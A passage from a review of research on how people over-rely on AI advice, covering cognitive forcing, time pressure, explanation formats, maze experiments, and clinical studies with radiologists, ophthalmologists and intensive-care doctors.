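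The order of advice mattered most for overreliers solving hard puzzles under time pressure. In the mixture group, they scored 55% on those puzzles when the advice came immediately and 70% when it came after their own answer. On easy puzzles they scored about the same either way, but answered faster with early advice. The other half of participants scored about the same with either order on hard puzzles, and answered faster with early advice.

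The two halves probably use advice differently. People who check a recommendation benefit from seeing it early even if it is wrong, because ruling it out solves part of the puzzle. Those who adopt it without checking benefit only when it is right, and answering first gives them something to compare it with. However, the increase from 55% to 70% comes from an exploratory analysis of about two dozen overreliers, so the true effect could be much smaller.

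### Designs that force people to think

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Medicine uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

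The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by giving the carbohydrate it would save and how similar its flavour was. The AI missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. The comparison group saw the same advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence.

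| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did far worse on these meals than if they had never seen the AI's mistake. Overall accuracy did not improve. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with cognitive forcing, which cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance. Mastrianni and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who had to decide first accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong.

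People rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences were not statistically significant. Still, Miller points out that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased the share of them who correctly chose both the ingredient and its replacement from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

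Dislike of having to answer first matters more under a deadline, because a hurried person has a reason to get around the extra step. She could type any answer just to reveal the advice, and the step would then take time without making her think.

Buçinca and colleagues do not report how long people took with each design, but a 30-second wait can be compared with a deadline. In the trauma simulation, a wait that began when the spoken report ended would have delivered the advice just as time ran out, while one that ran during the report would have used none of the clinicians' time to decide. A system can therefore hold back its advice without delaying the decision when information is still arriving.

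The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) in which people answered, saw advice and could then revise. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time after the advice usually made them rely on it less, presumably because changing an answer takes longer than keeping it. A hospital that asks doctors to answer first and then gives them only a few seconds to revise might therefore lead them to rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

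Explanations make that last stage longer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people also answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Compared with a suggestion alone, their second decision took 1.9 times as long when the system highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. If a suggestion alone took five seconds to consider, one with a written explanation would take 20, which is all the time the alien puzzle allowed for reconsidering.

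People spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. A system that already has the person's answer could save time by showing its explanation only when it disagrees. But then nobody would recheck the answer when the person and the AI had made the same mistake.

### Spam reviews, penalties and a 30-second bonus

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Its 302 paid online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answers. One group saw only the verdict. Another saw the verdict and highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, identified with a common method called LIME. The last group saw the verdict and a short explanation by ChatGPT.

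The ChatGPT explanations were unrelated to how the AI had reached its verdict. Haduong and Smith told ChatGPT which verdict to defend, and it could have defended the opposite one equally well. People could not easily catch this, because human accuracy on these reviews is about 55%, little better than guessing. Haduong and Smith also selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

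Each person judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure. In the mildest, every correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. Another added an 80-cent penalty for every mistake. The third was a time limit, under which a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith used two measures of reliance. One was how often people who had started with a wrong answer switched when the AI was right. The other was how often people who had started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. The latest version of the paper reports these changes relative to the same explanation with only a bonus:

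| | Penalty for mistakes | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Little change in switching to right advice; worse at resisting wrong advice | Little change in switching to right advice; worse at resisting wrong advice |
| Highlighted words | Better at switching to right advice; no change in resisting wrong advice | Worse at both |
| ChatGPT explanation | Worse at both | Worse at both |

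A ChatGPT explanation with only a bonus worked best, improving both measures compared with the verdict alone. Pressure cancelled that benefit, most clearly under the time limit. The only statistically significant declines were with ChatGPT explanations, apart from a small decline in switching to right advice under the penalty. With highlighted words, adding a penalty improved results, but only enough to offset the harm the highlighting did with a bonus alone, when it made people less willing to switch to right advice.

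The size of any gain in accuracy is unclear. Haduong and Smith report that the group given ChatGPT explanations was significantly more accurate overall than the other two, but their appendix lists the same accuracy for all three groups. The results on reliance are more useful, but they come from the same task, in which people were close to guessing.

The penalty and the time limit had opposite effects on effort. Under the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Under the time limit, they averaged 20 seconds a review, although they were allowed 30 and had taken about 30 without a limit. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

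These results differ from those of Tatasciore and Loft, whose fuller display helped people at both 25 and 12 seconds. The most plausible reason is that people could find the system's errors by comparing the chart in that display with the map, whereas a fluent paragraph about why a review sounds fake gives readers nothing to compare it with. Readers with time can at least judge whether the paragraph makes sense, but hurried readers may just accept it.

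A master's thesis by Greinecker (2025), *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, also combined a time limit with different explanations. In an online experiment, 239 people searched *Where's Waldo?* pictures with an AI's suggestion about whether Waldo was there. About a quarter saw only the suggestion, and the rest also saw the AI's confidence, a mock-up of LIME highlighting, or both. The time limit made people less accurate and more likely to follow the AI. Visual explanations made them faster and more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate.

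The extra compliance came mainly when the AI correctly said that Waldo was there and when it wrongly said that he was not. Greinecker worries that a doctor could dismiss a real tumour in the same way. Highlighting saved time here but lengthened the second decision in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. It can shorten the search if it comes before a person's answer, but afterwards it gives her one more thing to look at.

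### Fitting the help to the person

If some people check advice and others adopt it, a system could treat the two groups differently. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using the alien puzzle again and putting everyone under time pressure. To identify overreliers quickly, they inserted probe questions in which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. A person's responses to two probes predicted whether they would be an overrelier with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for a random guess.

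In the main experiment, 526 people spent about six minutes on two easy probes and other puzzles. Some then got help personalised to whether they overrelied on the AI. Overreliers saw advice immediately when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. The others saw advice on every puzzle, nearly always immediately. For comparison, some people got the policy meant for the opposite type, some always saw advice immediately, and some got a random mixture.

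| | Overreliers: score compared with the AI's | Overreliers: seconds | Others: score compared with the AI's | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 points | 32.5 | +5 points | 50.6 |
| Policy for the opposite type | −3 points | 37.5 | +8 points | 39.8 |
| Always at once | −3 points | 31.0 | +9 points | 43.5 |
| Random mixture | −10 points | 39.1 | +9 points | 48.6 |

Personalising made overreliers more accurate than any other policy did, and they were nearly as fast as when they always got advice early. It slowed the other half down without significantly changing their accuracy, and it did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

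Based on the table, a designer could skip the probes and withhold uncertain advice from everybody, which is simpler than personalising. The personalised policy withheld uncertain advice from overreliers, and the "opposite" policy withheld it from everyone else. Withholding it gave the best accuracy for overreliers. For the others, it gave the fastest decisions with no clear loss of accuracy, and they also rated it the most helpful.

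However, Swaroop and colleagues programmed the AI to be uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. No real recommender's uncertainty matches its errors this closely. With an ordinary confidence score, the system would withhold some good advice and show some bad advice. Probe questions would also be hard to use on a ward, since nobody should give doctors false advice about real patients. A hospital could use them in simulated cases during training, but doctors may check a case more carefully if they know it is simulated.

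In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted assistance to the user's current level of trust and report accuracy improvements of up to 20%. They also reduced overreliance by forcing pauses only at selected moments. This should take less time than pausing before every decision, although even one pause may take too long when there is only one decision to make.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a system that estimates mental overload from skin conductance and mouse movements. Accuracy was 41% without help and 62% when help arrived at moments of overload. Help given at deliberately wrong or random moments raised accuracy only to 51–55%, and people found mistimed help stressful. This is a reason to give people working against a deadline an explanation when they have attention to spare. In an emergency, though, they may be overloaded throughout, and a sensor could not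 find a good moment.

A system can also learn which kind of help works for whom. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. A reinforcement learning system, which improves its choices through feedback, decided whether to show a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. It based this on each person's skill and need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking), and on the AI's confidence. People were more accurate with this system than when they always got a recommendation with an explanation.

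The system optimized for either accuracy or learning, so the result does not show what it would select if it also optimized for speed. A designer could add a time penalty to its goal, but the system would then need to learn from many timed decisions, which are much easier to collect from online volunteers than from trauma teams.

### How far the puzzles represent urgent expert work

One difference is how much pressure the clocks applied. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula that compares the time a task requires with the time available:

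time pressure = J × (time required − time available) / time required

J converts the result to the rating scale the researchers use. In the alien puzzle, people without advice or a clock took 86 seconds, and the suggested limit was 60 seconds. The shortfall was (86 − 60) / 86, or about 30% of the time they needed. In the spam task, people took about 30 seconds without a limit, and the limit was 30 seconds, so there was no shortfall on average. They hurried anyway, which suggests that a visible countdown can encourage overreliance even when people have enough time. If so, removing an unnecessary clock might help more than rewriting the explanation.

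The participants also had little at stake. Swaroop and colleagues paid them 7 dollars each, with a 3-dollar bonus for the best performer in each group, and the patients were imaginary aliens, so a wrong prescription harmed no one. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to make AI-supported diagnoses when the stakes were higher. A doctor might therefore be less likely than a paid participant to accept advice hastily, if the patient's condition allows her the time.

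Paid participants may also overrely more than professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When a wrong AI suggestion came without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online workers 76%, so the tutors' expertise gave them only some protection from bad advice. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

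In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts also relied on advice more under a time limit, but the average weight they gave to the AI's estimate rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. This is much smaller than the rise in overreliance in the alien puzzle, from 41% to 59%, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The puzzle results therefore seem fairly useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but not its size.

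The timed puzzles are least informative about how much answering first would delay people in practice. Participants had to solve each alien's puzzle from scratch, since no previous experience could help, and answering before seeing the advice added 14 seconds under time pressure. A surgeon who recognises internal bleeding in ten seconds may have her answer before the recommendation appears, so holding it back would hardly delay her. A trainee would be delayed more, because she has to work the case out much as the participants did. She is also less likely to have a sound first answer to defend against bad advice.

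## Maze experiments on when an explanation is worth checking

In the alien puzzle, some people checked the AI's advice while others habitually adopted it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly a choice. They propose that people weigh the time and effort of checking a recommendation against what they stand to gain. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than working out the answer alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

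### Finding the way out

Participants, recruited and paid online, saw a maze with four exits and had to pick the one connected to the start. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Participants had practised with the AI beforehand and seen it make mistakes.

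Any explanation showed the AI's route to its chosen exit. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

| Format | What the person saw | How to find a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The suggested exit | Solve the maze |
| Written | A list of moves, such as "left, up, right" | Trace each move through the maze |
| Highlighted | The route as a red line | Look for a place where the line crosses a wall |
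| Incomplete | A red line that stops at the wall | Notice that the line never reaches the exit |
| Colour change | A red line that turns blue after crossing a wall | Notice the blue |

Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in hard ones it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. This mostly fits the account, because a highlighted route saves little work in a maze that takes a few seconds to solve and a lot in one that takes minutes. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in medium mazes, so a designer cannot use the account to predict how hard a task must be before an explanation helps.

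People who read written directions overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the red line, although both formats gave the same route. They did no better than people with no explanation. The format mattered because following a long list of moves through a maze is about as much work as solving it.

The colour change worked best. None of the 15 people who saw it in hard mazes accepted a wrong exit, although each saw only three wrong suggestions, so a larger group might have missed some. This format is hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. A program that turns the line blue must detect that the route has broken the rules, and a real system that could detect this could correct its advice instead. The plain red line is a more realistic model for designers, since the system displays its route and the person spots the error.

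In another experiment, 114 participants solved hard mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher, which suggests that they could have caught some of those mistakes at the lower reward but did not think it worth the effort.

The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to see an explanation. For each maze, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with its explanation as well. The offer with the explanation started at 50 credits. It fell to 25 if the person accepted it and rose to 75 if they refused, and it kept adjusting over five choices to estimate how much they would give up. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written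 directions. They therefore gave up the most for the explanations that saved the most work. But highlighting had not clearly reduced overreliance in medium mazes, so people may value an explanation that does little to help them catch errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. They suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it harder to accept advice unchecked, rather than by making the advice easier to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article about the research, Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

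### When checking beats accepting everything

The mazes show when people choose to check, but a person can check and still make worse decisions than if she had accepted everything. Some simple arithmetic shows when this happens. Suppose a decision has only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, and let:

- p be the probability that the advice is right
- d be the share of wrong advice that a person catches by checking
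- f be the share of right advice that she wrongly rejects after checking

She is correct when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

accuracy with checking = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

If she accepts everything, her accuracy is p. Subtracting p from the formula leaves (1 − p)d − pf, so checking makes her more accurate only if:

(1 − p)d > pf

The left side is the bad advice she catches and the right side is the good advice she throws away. These illustrative numbers show what can happen over 100 decisions when the advice is right 80% of the time:

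| | Accepts everything | Checks with time to read (d = 0.6, f = 0.05) | Checks in a rush (d = 0.2, f = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 88 | 76 |

With time to read, the decision-maker rejects four good recommendations to catch twelve bad ones. In a rush, she rejects eight good ones to catch four bad ones, so her best policy would be to accept everything. An observer who counted only the wrong advice she accepted would call this overreliance.

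Rearranging the rule shows that checking helps only when the system's accuracy is below d/(d + f), so a more accurate system requires a more reliable check. With time to read, checking helps if the system is right less than about 92% of the time. In a rush, that threshold falls to about 67%.

The rule doesn't account for the effort of checking or the stakes of the decision. In the example, unhurried checking adds eight correct decisions per 100. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 4 cents per decision. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth less than a tenth of a cent, and few people would read an explanation for that. A correct decision is worth far more to a trauma doctor, but the child's condition may worsen while she reads. The rule also overstates the benefit of checking when there are more than two options, because someone who notices that a recommended maze exit is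 wrong still has to find the right one among the other three.

An explanation can improve decisions by raising d or by lowering f. If the system is right 80% of the time, lowering f by one percentage point does as much good as raising d by four points, because the system gives four times as much right advice as wrong. This is why the fuller displays in the unmanned-vehicle experiments could make people more accurate while barely changing how many errors they caught.

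### Explanations that cannot reveal a mistake

A hard maze takes effort, but anyone who keeps going will find its one answer. More effort may not settle a diagnosis when the evidence supports two conditions equally well. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested explanations on decisions that were hard because of this kind of ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues had 200 participants read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, such as physician or surgeon. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. About 92% of them chose the same profession for the easiest biography, compared with about 47% for the hardest.

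Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions about easy biographies. The benefit shrank as decisions became harder and disappeared for the hardest, where explanations may have increased overreliance. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from 14 biographies. A similar pattern in how often people chose the right profession was not statistically significant.

Roughly the opposite happened in the mazes, where a red line through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. A highlighted word only shows what influenced the AI. Someone torn between physician and surgeon can read the highlights in a second, but the highlights don't raise d or bring that person any closer to knowing which is right.

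The cost-benefit account can explain the results for the hard biographies if the cost of checking means how hard it is to find out whether the advice is right, since no amount of reading would have shown that. It fits the results for the easy biographies less well. People could judge those for themselves, so explanations should have made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. Perhaps an odd highlight made people who had skimmed the biography reread it, but the experiment did not test this.

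Vasconcelos and colleagues also used ideal explanations, in which a flaw in the route always meant the exit was wrong. Real systems, however, can give right advice for a wrong reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but some people saw explanations that described features of a different style.

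Since all the advice was right, every mistake by someone who saw it was a wrongful rejection, so the results give f directly:

| What people saw | Correct answers | Right advice rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| Advice and an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 14.0% |

The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between incorrect explanations and no explanation was not. If a recommender were right 80% of the time, raising f from 7.5% to 14% would waste about five more good recommendations out of every 100 it made. People would have to catch an extra 26% of the wrong recommendations to make up for that.

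The cost-benefit account leaves out this danger because it equates checking an explanation easily with checking the recommendation easily. As with the surgeon's heat map, a flaw in an explanation does not prove that the advice is wrong. Bad explanations may also make people worse at checking later. After the AI was gone, people who had seen incorrect explanations described the three styles less accurately than people who had seen only advice.

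### Why people barely look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer inside one explanation, and 87% of participants did not notice it.

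Everyone who met the hidden instruction had already given the same answer as the AI, on the easiest case in the set. They had little reason to read on, so missing the instruction was not necessarily careless. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed and about 41% of those where they disagreed. People are therefore much more likely to find an AI error when they check a disagreement, which fits the extra time they spent on those cases.

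Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts this well. Looking only briefly did no obvious harm either. People's final answers were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than twenty, probably because they spent longer on the cases they found hard.

Effort alone does less to explain how people responded after disagreeing with the AI. Written explanations took the longest to consider, yet they changed the most minds. People with no experience of AI who read them switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. These figures come from an exploratory breakdown of the data, so they are only suggestive. If they hold up, these readers spent time on a long explanation and learned almost nothing about whether to believe the AI.

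### When an explanation makes the system seem more reliable

An explanation can change how reliable a person thinks the system is, as well as how easily she can check it. In the illustrative example, someone with time to read should check advice that is right 80% of the time. If a fluent explanation convinced her that the advice was right 95% of the time, she would expect checking 100 decisions to catch three mistakes but make her lose almost five good recommendations. Stopping the checks would then seem sensible, even though the system had not improved.

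Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for these opposing effects. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. People answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. The researchers had set the AI to be right only half of the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. Afterwards, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome.

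Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to giving up a right answer for wrong advice:

| Link between perceived transparency and adopting wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed less of its wrong advice. The researchers interpret this as more careful checking. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and each of these was associated with following more of its wrong advice. This effect was stronger, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent tended to follow more of its wrong advice.

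This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Matschak and colleagues inferred checking from people's answers rather than measuring it. People rated the AI at the end, so they may have rated it as competent because they had followed it, rather than the other way round. The total also concerns how transparent the AI seemed, which explanations raised only modestly. The correlation between actually seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

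An experiment with medical students gives stronger evidence, because it compares the same advice with and without an explanation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 students diagnose 15 cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from a version of GPT-4 that was right about 73% of the time, and then revised their answers. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right of the abdomen. Accuracy here means the probability that a student gave to the right diagnosis:

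| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

An earlier version of the work, *AI Transparency Paradox*, breaks the results down by the students' first answers. The worst losses came when a student started with the right diagnosis and the AI then gave wrong advice. These students gave the right diagnosis a 36% probability if the advice came without reasons, but only 21% if it came with them.

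Explanations made the students worse at resisting the AI's mistakes, even though the reasons were short and the students earned more for accurate answers. The effort of checking therefore does not explain the result. Khanna and colleagues attribute it to the AI producing equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong advice. Judging by how far the students revised their answers, they overestimated the AI's reliability even without explanations, and explanations increased that overestimate by another three or four percentage points.

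Explanations still raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so "paradox" makes the result sound worse than it was. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any system that was right more than about 44% of the time. With this system, explanations would do more harm than good only if a point lost to wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained from right advice. It could matter that much if a system tends to fail on the most dangerous cases, and a hospital would need to find out whether its own does.

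A second trial was less favourable to explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. If correct explanations really had no benefit, even a few misleading ones would make explaining do more harm than good for such students.

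Knowledge seems to offer some protection against an AI's mistakes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced primary care doctors benefited either way. A doctor who knows what a condition looks like can compare the explanation with the patient, which a novice can't do no matter how much time she has.

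### What a deadline would change

None of these experiments compared a short deadline with a longer one, so the worked example's figures for rushed checking are still guesses. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect time pressure to make checking harder. They cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that researchers had validated the tool. A doctor could use that evidence to estimate p, and so decide in advance whether hurried checks are worth attempting.

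But a deadline also makes it harder to solve a maze without an explanation. In 20 seconds, a person may be unable to solve the maze but still have time to see that a red line crosses a wall. If so, time pressure would make the red line more valuable and a list of written moves useless. That would fit the earlier results with deadlines, where the Recommender's chart still helped and ChatGPT's paragraphs about hotel reviews did not.

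Adding a countdown to the medium mazes would test this directly. Highlighting did not clearly reduce overreliance in those mazes, perhaps because people had time to solve them on their own. If the countdown left too little time for that, highlighting should begin to reduce overreliance, but written directions should not.

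## Doctors given explained recommendations

Even if an explanation makes a doctor more accurate, using it may take longer than an emergency allows. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows*, which the journal Human Factors published in 2026, examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' speed, accuracy, workflow and opinion of the system. Few medical studies use speed as a main measure. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable results, 39 used accuracy as their main measure and only 9 used time or efficiency.

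An explanation can save time compared with a recommendation alone. In 2021, *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* tested ophthalmologists on detecting fungal infection in images of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Novices took longer per image with the AI's advice alone than with no help. When the advice came with a heat map, they were faster than with the advice alone and not significantly slower than with no help. Perhaps the map showed them where to look, whereas without it they rechecked the whole image when they doubted the advice. More experienced ophthalmologists showed the same pattern, but those differences could be due to chance.

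In other work, explanations take a lot of time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight participants counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They used an AI either from the start or as a quality check afterwards, with or without explanations. Explanations roughly doubled the median time, and so did using the AI as a later check. Participants were most accurate when they used the AI as a later check with explanations, which would take about four times as long as using it from the start without them if the two effects multiply. That delay may be acceptable for a sleep recording, but not for a child who may need blood within a minute.

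Explanations may also fail to improve decisions, which would waste the extra time. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, studied 87 optometrists deciding on referrals for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They would have done far better by accepting all of the AI's advice, so their difficulty was knowing when to disagree. Explanations did not improve their accuracy, and one of the two kinds tested made them accept more wrong advice.

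### Explanations of dangerous advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a badly flawed AI system. In an online survey, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

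Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced each prediction. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure.

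| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps undid only about a fifth of the harm from the biased models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so even that improvement could be due to chance, though a larger benefit is also possible.

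The heat maps did reveal the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted feature was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable and then disregard it when making the diagnosis. The surgeon whose heat map highlights a steel instrument would have to do the same while her patient bled. Most of the harm from the biased predictions remained even though the clinicians in the study had no patient in front of them.

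Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, came closer to hospital conditions by putting 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. The simulated patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse asked how much fluid to give over the next hour, and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor chose the doses, saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations on a large screen, and confirmed or changed the doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

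Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to confirm with so few doctors. They seem to have reacted to the dose itself, which an intensive-care doctor can recognise as dangerous without knowing why the system chose it. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, but their fluid doses were not.

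The experiment is a poor test of whether a good explanation can help doctors recognize bad advice, because the explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. It also could not measure the effect of each explanation separately, since all four appeared together. The doctors were not under time pressure either, and they took 5.4 minutes per patient on average.

The study also gives some reason to doubt doctors' opinions of explanations. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a similar gap between opinion and behavior in a survey of 33 physicians. Although 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, half trusted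 false diagnoses that came with explanations.

### Pointing at the image or showing similar cases

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. One marked the part of the X-ray the advice was based on, and the other showed a similar image from an earlier case. The 220 participants were radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine.

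| Diagnoses that were correct | Marked area | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI's advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the image also reduced the time doctors spent considering the advice, which might make it the better choice in an emergency, but it made them quicker to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Everyone saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than advice alone.

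*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared AI predictions with and without an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase is about seven more correct answers out of 875, and could have come from looking at the scans again. When surgeons changed their answers after seeing the heat map, 31% of the changes were wrong.

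Heat maps have done no better at preventing overreliance. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In another experiment, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

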